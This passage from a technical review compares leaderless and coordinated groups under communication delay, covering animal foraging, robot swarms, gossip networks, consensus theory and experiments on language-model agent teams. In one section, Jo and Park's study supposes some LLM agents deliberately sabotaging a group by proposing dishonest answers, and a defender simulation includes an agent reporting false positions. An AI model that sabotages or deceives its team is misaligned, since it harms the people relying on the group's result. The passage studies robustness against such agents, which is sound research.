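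Groups usually take longer to notice that conditions have improved than that they have worsened. Nearly the whole group is out foraging when conditions worsen, so it finds out at once, but only a few explorers are out when conditions improve, or none if members think good conditions are very unlikely. The difference can disappear when members lose little by making a trip, because many then keep foraging through bad spells.

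Kim and colleagues also tested altered versions of the best mix, simulating each 1,000 times for 20,000 steps. Explorers whose thresholds were too high made the group slow to resume foraging. Explorers with very low thresholds made more members forage in good conditions, but the losses from constant sampling exceeded the gain. Diversity in thresholds helped only among the explorers; it was harmful among the cautious majority, because its members no longer went out together when conditions were good.

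### When the world changes too fast to explore

Explorers are useful only if conditions last long enough for the rest of the group to benefit. Even if their results prove that conditions are good now, the belief for the next step can't exceed 1 − ε. With a cautious threshold of 0.7, the return from acting on such news depends on ε as follows:

| Switching probability, ε | Average length of a good spell | Highest possible belief | Expected return per trip at that belief |
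|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.174 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 steps | 0.7 | 0 |

At ε = 0.3, even perfect information about the present has no value at the next step, so collecting it is not worthwhile. The best group therefore consists entirely of cautious members who stay at home.

The cost of a trip also matters, because a mix is best only if the cautious threshold lies between ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1 and the standard success rates, this means a cost between 0.26 and 0.74. Below that range everyone should always forage, and above it nobody should.

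### The delay the model leaves out

The preprint of *Daring few, patient many* opens with the claim that delays in spreading information can outweigh the benefits of coordination in a changing environment. Its model doesn't test this claim, because every member sees every result as soon as the foragers return. The model instead shows how well a mix of explorers and followers can do without such delays.

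The published abstract no longer includes the claim. The paper explains that giving both kinds of group the same information isolates what a group loses when its members decide for themselves. This is a reasonable way to study how labour should be divided, but it doesn't show whether leaderless groups spread information well enough to benefit. The University of Colorado Boulder adds the condition that communication must be good.

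Kim and colleagues hypothesize that the basic structure, a minority of explorers and a synchronized majority, would survive imperfect communication, though a group might need more explorers to make up for lost information.

More explorers could compensate for reports that go missing, but probably not for reports that arrive late. If the cautious majority knows everything about conditions L steps ago but nothing more recent, its belief can be at most 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2ε)^L. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.705 after four steps and 0.664 after five, so with reports five steps old the majority can't reach its threshold of 0.7 however many explorers there are. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since trips at a belief of 0.664 lose on average. At ε = 0.01, the majority could still reach the threshold with reports up to 45 steps old. This rough calculation supports the preprint's opening claim, at least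 for followers who have no fresh information of their own.

Fast communication can also reduce exploration. Kim's explorers keep their low thresholds whatever they learn from others, but *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) considers social networks whose members tend to adopt whichever action currently looks best. If information travels quickly, they all learn which action that is, and too few try anything else. The networks with the highest long-run welfare had a large, tightly linked centre that received information from much smaller groups through weak links. In networks like these, some delay helps maintain exploration.

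### Hasty and deliberate members

Members can also differ in how much evidence they need before they decide. *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks* (Karamched, Stickler and colleagues, 2020) models a group choosing between two options. Each member gathers noisy private evidence and chooses once the evidence for one option reaches the member's threshold θ. Choices are final, and everyone sees each choice immediately but not the evidence behind it.

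A first chooser with threshold θ is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.73 for θ = 1. Others whose evidence leans the same way follow at once. In a group of 15,000 members who all have a threshold of 1, about 54.5 percent follow if the first choice is correct and 45.5 percent follow if it is wrong. The remaining members look at how many followed. If fewer than half did, most of the private evidence must point the other way, so they choose the other option. After a wrong first choice, the remaining members therefore choose correctly, but nearly half the group has already made an irreversible mistake.

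A few hasty members can make that mistake on everyone's behalf. Suppose some members have a threshold of 0.5 and the rest have a threshold of 1. By the paper's formula, the best number of hasty members is

4π · θ_max · ln N / θ_min²,

where θ_max and θ_min are the two thresholds. For 15,000 members this is about 480, or 3 percent of the group. The first choice then comes in about 40 percent of the time it would take in the uniform group. It is right with probability only 0.62, but roughly half of the hasty members refuse to follow it when it is wrong, and the deliberate majority can infer the correct option from who followed and who didn't. A wrong first choice misleads under 2 percent of the group instead of 45 percent.

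As with Kim's explorers, the best number of hasty members grows with the logarithm of group size. But this mix works only if members know one another's thresholds. If they assume everyone is like themselves, they give the first choice too much weight, and when that choice is wrong, about half of the group again follows it. Kim's members don't need this knowledge because they see whether each trip succeeded, and a success means the same whoever made the trip.

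The options in this model never change, and members can't revise a choice. The model therefore shows how a mix can speed up a first decision, but not how it affects the response to a later change.

### Robots that never change their minds

In *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019) swapped the qualities of two sites 12,000 seconds into a 40,000-second simulation. Each robot visits the site it favours, advertises it for longer on average if it is better, and then applies the voter rule, copying one random neighbour.

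When one site was three times as good as the other, a swarm of 100 robots agreed on it and stayed there after the sites' qualities were swapped. Once all the robots favoured the same site, copying could not bring back the other opinion. The researchers then made ten robots stubborn, five for each site. A stubborn robot never changes its opinion, so it keeps visiting its site and advertises it for longer if the quality improves. With these ten, swarms of 100 to 10,000 robots switched to the better site after the swap, except for a swarm of 100 choosing between sites that differed in quality by only 5 percent.

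Adding more stubborn robots made matters worse when the sites were so similar. The paper's equations for very large swarms explain why. Let x and y be the shares of ordinary robots favouring the worse and the better site, and s the share of stubborn robots, half of them for each site. Supporters of the worse site advertise for less time and so reconsider more often. In the long run, the flows in the two directions balance when

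1.05 · x · (y + s/2) = y · (x + s/2).

If s is small, the 5 percent advantage brings nearly all the ordinary robots to the better site. If s is large, the stubborn robots keep reintroducing both opinions faster than this slight advantage can separate them. Solving the equation gives the following shares, including the stubborn robots themselves:

| Swarm size | Stubborn robots | Share of the swarm on the worse site |
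|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 45% |

Ten stubborn robots make up a tenth of the swarm of 100, which helps explain why it failed. Small swarms also fluctuate more, which the equation leaves out. As in Kim's model, a large group needs only a tiny share of unusual members, but here the main problem with having too many is disagreement.

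Prasetyo and colleagues got similar results without stubborn robots by letting every robot occasionally switch opinion at random after copying. In a swarm of 10,000, a switching probability of 0.001 worked about as well as ten stubborn robots. Higher probabilities made the swarm respond faster but agree less. An engineer can tune this probability to the task, whereas a few stubborn robots work reasonably well without tuning.

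Stubbornness is a crude substitute for exploration, since a stubborn robot keeps supporting its site even when its measurements are poor. Reina, Zakir and colleagues, in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, warn that two opposed groups of inflexible members can leave a population undecided. Whether this happens depends on how the other members respond to disagreement. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, found that swarms often reached deadlock when robots copied a conflicting opinion directly. Swarms did better with cross-inhibition, where robots first drop their own opinion. Experiments with 50 physical robots closely matched the predictions.

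Cross-inhibition can protect a swarm from a stubborn minority, but it may be less helpful after a change, because it can also suppress a minority that is right. In Talamali and colleagues' fully connected swarm, it let the majority silence the few robots that had found a better site.

A gentler approach is to mix robots that differ only in how they use their neighbours' opinions. Zakir, Salahshour and colleagues (2024) combined robots that follow the majority of their neighbours with robots that copy just one neighbour. Swarms of majority-followers usually decide faster when the options stay the same, but adding some single-neighbour copiers could make them respond better to change. This is probably because copiers are more likely to adopt a new opinion while it is rare. If one robot in ten favours a new site, a copier adopts that opinion with probability 0.1, whereas a robot that follows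 the majority of nine randomly chosen neighbours adopts it with probability 0.0009.

All these mixes keep a second opinion available in the group. Under Kong and colleagues' rule, the members that became asocial after a mistake also did this, but they relied on their own observations and could rejoin the others later.

### Members with no preference

Some members may affect a decision without contributing any information. Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, modelled groups in which a few informed members prefer different directions and the others have no preference. Each member has a heading θ that changes according to

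d²θ/dt² = α sin(φ − θ) + κ Σ sin(θ_j − θ) − γ dθ/dt.

The first term pulls the member towards its preferred direction φ with strength α, which is close to zero for uninformed members. The second pulls it towards the headings θ_j of the members it is linked to. The third is damping, which slows any turn.

If the informed members' preferences are similar, the group settles on a direction between them. The researchers simulated 30 members in two tightly knit halves joined by a single link, with preferred directions about 17 degrees apart. When the uninformed members had no damping, the difference in heading across that link swung back and forth before settling, but with damping the swings died down quickly.

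As preferences move further apart, the compromise eventually disappears, and the group can end up favouring one side. Damping does not change the angle at which this happens, but it slows the group's departure from the old compromise. If the group is observed only briefly, the compromise therefore appears to persist under stronger disagreement than it can.

Uninformed members therefore give the group more time, which is useful if the disagreement soon passes. But the model has no correct direction and no changing environment, so we cannot use it to determine when the extra time helps. In the theory of starling flocks, friction of this kind makes a turn fade before it crosses a large flock. If informed members change direction because their surroundings have changed, damping by uninformed members would probably lengthen the adoption delay.

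## The view that a coordinator should decide when time is short

The members of a leaderless group can settle a disagreement only by changing one another's minds, and they may not have time for that. Some researchers therefore recommend a coordinator, a member that collects the others' reports, decides and tells everyone what to do. A group with a coordinator is no longer leaderless, at least for that decision. Members who follow orders don't need to be persuaded, so the adoption delay almost disappears. But the transmission delay can grow, because the coordinator has to receive the news, find time to consider it and send out an order.

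People often turn to a leader when they feel threatened. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two groups of boys at a summer camp each appointed a captain after learning about the other group.

### How long persuasion takes

Suppose the members of a group want to agree on a number, such as the hour at which to break camp, and talk in random pairs. In each conversation, one member listens and moves a fraction a of the way from its own opinion towards the speaker's. If a is the same for everyone, differences of opinion shrink exponentially. The time they take to do so, counted in how often each member has listened, is

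τ = (n − 1)/(n·a),

where n is the number of members. Differences fall to a tenth of their original size after 2.3τ. If listeners move a quarter of the way each time, members of a group of 10 have to listen about eight times each, and members of a group of 100 about nine times. Group size matters little because many pairs can talk at once.

Differences in stubbornness matter much more. Suppose one member of the ten moves only 1 percent of the way each time it listens. The other nine soon agree with one another, leaving only the gap between them and the stubborn member. Because they hear that member only one time in nine, they close about 2.8 percent of the gap each round, and the stubborn member closes another 1 percent. The gap takes about 61 rounds of listening to shrink to a tenth of its original size, seven times as long as before.

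The stubborn member also decides most of the outcome. On average, each member's influence on the final agreement is proportional to 1/a, which is 100 for the stubborn member and 4 for each of the nine others, so the stubborn member supplies 100/136, or 74 percent, of the final opinion. After a long discussion, the group has acquired an informal leader with no special knowledge. It could have saved that time by asking a better-informed member to decide at the start.

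A group that makes many similar decisions can find out who is well informed. Suppose that after each decision, the group multiplies each member's reputation by the quality of their judgement relative to the average, and that one member of ten is consistently 10 percent better than the rest. If everyone starts with equal reputation, that member has a ninth of the others' combined reputation. This ratio grows by 10 percent per decision, so after about 46 decisions the member has nine times their combined reputation. This method could work for choosing who leads a hunt, but it is too slow for an unfamiliar emergency.

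A coordinator also saves messages. In a group of 10, sending nine reports to the coordinator and nine orders back takes 18 messages, compared with 90 for a single round in which everyone writes to everyone else. The coordinator can notice when two members are about to do the same job and send one elsewhere.

A coordinator can act quickly by imposing its own opinion, but then the group is only as accurate as one member. In the earlier example, the group would be right 70 percent of the time instead of 98 percent. To keep the accuracy gained by pooling, the coordinator has to spend time reading the reports.

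### Combining 64 reports

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

Suppose combining two reports into one takes one step. Summarizing 64 reports requires 63 combinations, so a coordinator working alone needs 63 steps. With 32 processors, the work takes only six steps. Each processor combines two reports in the first step, 16 of them combine the results in the second, and so on until one summary remains. With fewer processors, each first combines an equal share of the reports, and then they merge their results in pairs, which takes between 6 and 63 steps in total.

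| Processors | Steps to combine each share | Steps to merge the results | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 32 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Eight processors already remove most of the delay. The benefit depends on how fast the environment changes. A majority vote of 64 members, each right with probability 0.7, is almost never wrong if it is used immediately. If the environment switches with probability ε = 0.01 at each step, the tree's answer is still right 94 percent of the time when it arrives, but the lone coordinator's answer is right only 64 percent of the time, which is worse than the 70 percent that members would achieve by deciding alone.

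The tree is fast because many processors work at once, which is also possible without anyone at the top. Suppose each of 64 members keeps a running total and swaps it with a different partner in each round, following a list that the group drew up beforehand. After one round every total covers two members, after two rounds four, and after six rounds all 64. Everyone then has the answer, so nobody has to send it back down. The members send 384 messages this way. In this example, a coordinator who collects reports and returns orders would reduce that to 126 messages but would not save time.

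The example also assumes that all the reports arrive together. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) studied organisations whose information keeps arriving. One disadvantage they list for large organisations is that processing delay crowds out recent information. Sharing the work among more managers doesn't always solve this because, as they explain, a manager who is processing a subordinate's report can't process current data at the same time.

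When reports keep arriving, they can also queue. If r reports arrive per minute on average, at random times, and a coordinator can handle an average of m per minute, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from a report's arrival until the coordinator has dealt with it as 1/(m − r) minutes. The formula assumes that handling times also vary randomly. For a coordinator who can handle ten reports a minute, this average is 12 seconds when five arrive per minute, one minute when nine arrive, and ten minutes when 9.9 arrive. Members probably send most reports when a lot is changing, so the queue is likely to be longest when the group most needs a quick decision.

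### Assigning work in advance

Developers face the same choice when several language models, usually called agents, work on one job. They can have one agent direct the others or let the agents organise themselves. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how long teams took under both arrangements.

A team can save time only on work that its members can do side by side. If a fraction f of a job can be divided up in this way, Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits the speed of s agents to

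1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

times that of one agent. For five agents this is about 3.6 when f is 0.9, but only 1.2 when f is 0.2. No coordinator can do better than this limit.

Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed data or drew a picture in code. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the number that depended on earlier ones varied. In one experiment the researchers assigned every subtask to an agent in advance, while in the other the agents chose subtasks themselves and discussed the choice by message.

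Teams whose work was assigned in advance had a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent. The median for self-organising teams was 0.88 times, so they typically finished later than one agent would have alone. They sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent communicated but completed no work. Some agents edited the same file at once, replaced a teammate's finished work or started a subtask before the work it depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests during the work was 19 in self-organising teams and 4 in teams with preassigned work.

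These conflicts arise partly from outdated information. The assignment didn't change during a run, but the shared files did, so an agent working from an old version could overwrite a newer one. Giving each file to one agent avoids this without faster communication.

Self-organising teams did have the advantage that agents could take over work a slow teammate had not started. Agents waited an average of 1.42 seconds for the slowest member of their team, compared with 2.64 seconds when the assignments were fixed.

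The experiment measured elapsed time directly, but its design favors coordinators. The researchers divided the work before the clock started, so the faster teams had no coordinator that had to read reports, make a plan or revise it. The result shows how much time a good plan can save if making it takes no time and the job stays the same. If the job changed halfway through, someone would have to make a new plan while the others waited or carried on with the old one.

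### Coordinators that have to work during the task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, including designs with coordinators that worked during the task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work.

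The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated over several rounds. Centralised teams had a coordinator that divided up the task and checked the results, and hybrid teams added some direct contact between workers. Every design had the same total budget for reasoning, so a team that coordinated more had less left for the task.

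| Design | Tasks completed correctly | Turns per task | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | about 11 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | about 11 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | about 11 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and the last column multiplies the number of turns by the average number of messages per turn. The coordinator saved neither turns nor messages, which is less surprising in teams of about three workers than it would be in larger ones. Three peers who all write to one another send six messages per round, the same number as when three workers each send a report to a coordinator and receive an order back. The saving was large in the earlier example of 10 members because there were more pairs of members to connect.

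The best design depended on the task. In financial analysis, different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Centralised teams succeeded 63 percent of the time and decentralised teams 61 percent, compared with 35 percent for single agents. Crafting in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A centralised team assigned researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately. Single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time, decentralised teams 33 percent and centralised teams 28 percent.

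Coordinators reduced confusion slightly. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralised teams, 3.2 percent in decentralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams. The hybrid rate suggests that adding a coordinator without removing the direct links can make these failures more common. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, so making the best-informed member the coordinator may waste its abilities.

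The study measures the overhead of coordination in turns, messages and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). These don't convert directly into seconds, because several agents can take their turns at the same time. The correct answers also stayed the same throughout each task, so a slow team lost part of its reasoning budget but never acted on a situation that had already changed.

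### Waiting for the slowest member

A coordinator that waits for every report before deciding is as slow as the slowest member. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed three language models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In an average round, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds and the slowest took 370.6. Leaving out the slow model beforehand would not have solved this, because on easier problems the slowest model varied from round to round.

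The researchers wrote a protocol in which the coordinator applies a quorum. It sends out the problem, collects answers and sends these back to the agents so they can revise their own. Once two of three agents have given the same answer in two successive rounds, the coordinator accepts that answer and cancels any work still in progress. The comparison system's coordinator waited for all the agents in every round and took a majority vote at the end.

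With commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the quorum cut the average time from 72.5 to 26.4 seconds on AIME problems and from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's in the main comparison.

Requiring agreement in two successive rounds was important because the first agreement can be wrong. Two agents may agree on 17 while a third answers 13, and then one of the two may notice a mistake and switch. When the coordinator accepted the first agreement, accuracy on school mathematics dropped from about 98 percent to 85 percent. Requiring agreement in three or four successive rounds took longer and brought no further gain.

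Choosing a quorum size meant trading speed against accuracy, as it does in honeybee swarms. In a team of five working on olympiad problems, accepting any single answer took 17 seconds but was almost never correct. Requiring three matching answers took 1,346 seconds and was correct about 43 percent of the time. Requiring all five to match took 1,695 seconds and was no more accurate.

Ruan and colleagues measured elapsed time on problems that didn't change. Both of their systems used a coordinator, so the results aren't evidence that having one is better. They do show that much of a coordinator's delay can come from its rule for when to stop waiting, which is easy to change. A leaderless group can also stop waiting once a quorum has responded.

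### When the coordinator fails

If the coordinator fails, the group gets no decision until it notices the failure and appoints a replacement, whereas it loses only one report if an ordinary member fails. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) examines how long this delay can last if some agents deliberately sabotage the group.

In the systems Jo and Park criticise, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the proposal doesn't get enough votes, the group starts again, in some systems with a new leader each time. Their alternative has no leader. Several agents answer the question at the same time, and a separate group of evaluators scores all the answers. The evaluators share their scores and combine them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A dishonest minority can't move this point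 far. Every evaluator then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

In simulations, the leaderless system took about 221 seconds to reach agreement, regardless of how many agents were dishonest. The delay in the leader-based systems rose almost in proportion to the number of dishonest agents, because the simulation made each dishonest agent the leader in turn before any honest one.

The simulation shows the worst case. If three of nine agents are dishonest, the group needs four leaders to reach an honest one when all three dishonest agents lead first, but only 10/7, or about 1.4, on average when it tries leaders in random order. Random failures would therefore add much less delay than the simulation suggests. An attacker who knows who will lead next could still cause the worst case, so a group with enemies has more reason to avoid leaders than a group whose members only break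 down sometimes.

Jo and Park also report that the leaderless system answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two forms of voting on a leader's proposal. They assumed that the leader's proposal ranked about a third or halfway down the list of answers, so this comparison is weak evidence about groups that choose a good leader. The questions did not change over time, so a late answer was as good as an early one.

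### A commander against moving intruders

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes experiments in which the environment did change during the task. Four simulated defenders had to stop two or four intruders from entering a region within 40 seconds. Language models chose tasks for both sides once a second, and ordinary control software carried out the movements. In the main experiment, every agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model. The defenders could see only part of the arena, so they depended on one another's reports.

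The researchers compared three kinds of team. In the first, a commander assigned tasks to all four defenders. In the second, which they call the consensus team, the defenders held an auction. Each defender calculated a bid for every possible task, such as chasing a particular intruder, and passed on the highest bids it knew of. Each task went to the highest bidder, and the others turned to their next-best options. Defenders in the third team calculated bids the same way but held no auction, so each took the task it valued most.

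Intruders got through in 32 percent of episodes against the commander's team, 29 percent against the independent defenders and 15 percent against the consensus team. These figures combine four network conditions, with 240 episodes for each team. The difference between the commander's team and the independent defenders was small enough to be due to chance, but the consensus team's lead over both was not.

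The independent defenders often chased the same intruder. On a perfect network, two or more of them had chosen the same task in 68 percent of checks, but this never happened in the consensus team. The auction therefore settled conflicts as well as a commander would, without sending every conflict to one place. It was also quick, because a defender accepted the result once its own list of winners had stayed the same for three rounds of messages, each lasting a tenth of a second.

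Unlike a discussion, an auction gives a leaderless team a fixed rule for turning its members' preferences into a decision. Ullah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which robots that reached agreement through rounds of debate succeeded less often than robots with a central planner. The self-organising programmers in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment also had to negotiate by message. A leaderless team seems to need a fixed rule, and much of what looks like an advantage of coordinators may really be an advantage of having such a rule.

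Poor communication hurt the commander's team most. When radios reached only 15 units, about the distance between neighbouring defenders, 61 percent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The share of episodes in which intruders got through rose by 18 percentage points for the commander's team and fell by 2 for the consensus team. When messages were lost in bursts, that share rose by 10 points for the commander's team, though this estimate is uncertain, and did not change for the consensus team. Scattered losses at the same average rate made almost no difference to any team, presumably because the defenders repeated their reports every tenth of a second.

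In a fifth condition, one defender reported false positions. The commander's failure rate rose by 12 points and the consensus team's by 5, although chance could explain both increases. The researchers never had the commander send false reports, so they did not test the most damaging failure a centralised team can have.

Slow or lost orders can't explain all of the commander's poor results, because intruders got past its team in 25 percent of episodes even on a perfect network. The commander hardly ever sent anyone to look for intruders, so its defenders almost always stayed at their posts before the first sighting, while defenders in the other two teams spent about half their time scouting. In Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić's terms, the commander's team had no explorers. When the researchers gave the commander a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the failure rate on a perfect network fell to 13 percent,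 close to the consensus team's average with the cheaper model. A more capable coordinator might therefore do as well as an auction when communication is reliable.

The intruders' movement makes this a better test of delay than the experiments with fixed questions, but the simulation paused while a model generated its response. The median response time was 2.0 seconds for the cheaper model and 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, and each response advanced the game by only a tenth of a second. An intruder can travel 2 units per second along each axis, so during a real wait of 5.7 seconds it could move about 11 units along one axis, which is more than the radius of the defended region (at most 10 units).

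Without the pauses, the commander might compare better. It needs one response from a model before it can give orders, while an auction with up-to-date bids has to wait for the slowest of four. If response times followed an exponential distribution, a common model of random waiting times, the slowest of four would take about twice as long on average as a single response. The defenders could avoid this wait by using their previous bids until new ones were ready, but they would sometimes chase an intruder that had already turned away.

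## Does delay grow with group size?

A coordinator's queue gets longer as more members send it reports, but a leaderless group may not slow down as it grows. Mosquitofish decided faster in bigger shoals, but when every Kilobot could hear every other, no swarm of more than ten moved to the better site. These findings are compatible because group size affects transmission delay and adoption delay differently.

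### How far news has to travel

Transmission delay depends partly on the number of hops, or how many times a message must be passed on to reach the farthest member. In a complete network, where every member is linked to every other, one hop is enough at any size. On a ring, each member has two neighbours and the farthest member is halfway round. On a square grid, a message between opposite corners travels the length of two sides. If each member is instead linked to four others at random, the first hop reaches four members, the second up to 12 more and the third up to 36 more, so a few hops cover a very large group.

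| Network | Hops for 100 members | Hops for 10,000 | Hops for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, four links each | at least 4 | at least 8 | at least 12 |
| Square grid | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
| Ring | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Most members of the grid also have four links, so the gap between the grid and the random network comes from where the links lead. Even a ring needs few hops once it has some long-distance links. Maranzatto and Michelen (2024) point out in *Age of gossip from connective properties via first passage percolation* that if each member of a ring gets one extra link to a random partner, the number of hops grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

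Animals that respond to their nearest neighbours have networks more like a grid. Since a turn crosses a starling flock at a constant speed, it should take about twice as long to cross a flock with eight times as many birds at the same density. In the simulated school of 1,000 fish described in *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools of Fish*, a turn also travelled at a constant speed, and the school was less well aligned until the turn had reached every fish.

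### How old the news is

Hops describe the path of a single message, but if the environment keeps changing, the usual age of a member's latest information matters more. Yates (2021), in *The Age of Gossip in Networks*, calculated this age for groups that communicate by gossip, where each member sends its latest information to randomly chosen neighbours at random times.

In Yates's model, a source always knows the current state of the world, and each change of state is a new version. The source contacts random members at a total rate of λ, so each of the n members hears from it directly at a rate of λ/n. Every member also sends messages at a total rate of λ, and the recipient keeps whichever version is newer. A member's version age is the number of versions by which it is out of date. If new versions also appear at a rate of λ, the average age in a complete network is at most

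1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

and only slightly less than that. This is about 5.2 versions for 100 members, 9.8 for 10,000 and 14.4 for a million.

The age of the information grows with group size, even though every member can reach every other directly, because a member can tell only one other at a time. The number of informed members roughly doubles at each step, so a larger group needs more steps.

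Yates found numerically that the average age on a ring of n members was about 1.25√n. *Age of Gossip in Networks with Community Structure (2021)* derived the constant, √(π/2). The age is therefore about 12 versions for 100 members, 125 for 10,000 and 1,250 for a million.

Srivastava and Ulukus (2026), in *Age of Gossip in Ring Networks With Non-Poisson Updates*, explain where the square root comes from. Consider the k members nearest to a given member. The source contacts one of them about every n/k time units, and the news then takes up to about k more time units to arrive. Increasing k shortens the first delay but lengthens the second, and their sum, n/k + k, is smallest when k = √n. They also prove that the age still grows as √n if members send messages at more regular intervals, as long as the intervals don't vary too much.

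Maranzatto and Michelen turned this reasoning into a general rule. Let B(m) be the number of members within m hops of a given member. The typical age is then proportional to the smallest m for which

m · B(m) ≥ n,

with a constant that depends on how many links members have. On a ring B(m) is about 2m, so the age grows as √n. On a grid it is about 2m², so the age grows as the cube root of n. In a random network B(m) multiplies with every hop, so the age grows only as log n, as it does in a complete network. For 10,000 members, m is 71 on the ring, 17 on the grid and 7 in a random network with four links each.

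Extra links to nearby members help much less. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks (2023)*, a survey of this research, reports that the age on a ring still grows as √n if every member gossips with any fixed number of its nearest neighbours. *Age of Gossip on Generalized Rings* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2023) reports that the number of neighbours must grow with the group to slow this growth. If members gossip with √n neighbours on each side, or 200 in total for a group of 10,000, the paper's upper limit on the age grows as the fourth root of n.

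For a large group with p = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the break-even lag was about 45 steps. If a time unit in Yates's model is one step and the group acts entirely on news spread by gossip, the average age of that news passes 45 steps at around 1,350 members on a ring and at more than 10 billion billion on a complete network.

All these results assume that the source contacts members no more often in a large group than in a small one. That assumption fits a drone that updates one sensor at a time, but animals also watch their surroundings, so a larger group collects more news. Suppose each member of a ring checks the state of the world once every 100 time units on average, whatever the group's size, and gossips as before. By Yates's equations, a lone member is on average 100 versions out of date, a member of a ring of ten is 14, and a member of a ring of 100 or of a million is 12. This number levels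 off as the ring grows because a member's freshest news nearly always comes from nearby members.

Yates notes, however, that if the source contacted only one member of a ring, the average age of members' information would grow in proportion to the number of members. Transmission delay therefore grows with group size mainly when few members can see what has changed, as when a predator approaches from one side.

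### Averaging opinions that arrive late

Groups that pool opinions by repeated averaging also have to settle their differences. In the standard model, each member i continuously moves its opinion x_i towards those of its neighbours:

dx_i/dt = Σ (x_j − x_i), summed over its neighbours j.

If links run both ways and connect the whole group, everyone ends up at the average of the starting opinions. How long that takes depends on the network's Laplacian matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each member. Each diagonal entry is the number of links that member has, and every other entry is −1 if the two members are linked and 0 if they aren't.

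Any disagreement in the group is a mixture of patterns that keep their shape as they fade, each at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the Laplacian. On a ring, a disagreement between one half and the other fades slowly, because most members have neighbours who nearly agree with them. A pattern in which high and low opinions alternate fades fastest. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to complete agreement, which does not fade. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ₂, is the rate at which the slowest disagreement fades, so it sets the speed of agreement.

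Now suppose that members respond to opinions as they were a time τ ago. A pattern of size y then changes according to

dy/dt = −λ y(t − τ).

If τ is too long, members go on correcting a disagreement they have already settled, overshoot, and then overcorrect in the other direction. In the borderline case the pattern swings forever without growing or shrinking, as y = cos(λt) does. Its rate of change is −λ sin(λt), which is −λ times the value of y a quarter of a cycle earlier. A quarter of a cycle lasts π/(2λ), so a longer delay makes the swings grow. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches this limit first, and the group agrees only if

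τ < π/(2λ_max).

*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) credits this theorem to *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004). For ten agents, the theorem gives the limits below, where the star is a network in which nine agents are each linked only to a central one.

| Network of ten | Weight of each link | λ₂ | λ_max | Longest delay tolerated |
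|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.157 |
| Ring | 1 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.393 |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.157 |
| Complete | 1/9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Ring | 1/2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.79 |

With unit weights and no delay, the complete network agrees about 26 times faster than the ring. Its disagreements shrink to a tenth in 0.23 time units, compared with 6 for the ring. But with a delay of 0.3, the complete network never agrees because its swings keep growing, while the ring still needs a little over five time units. The star tolerates no more delay than the complete network and agrees ten times more slowly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues likewise warn that networks with hubs (members with very many links) are fragile to delays.

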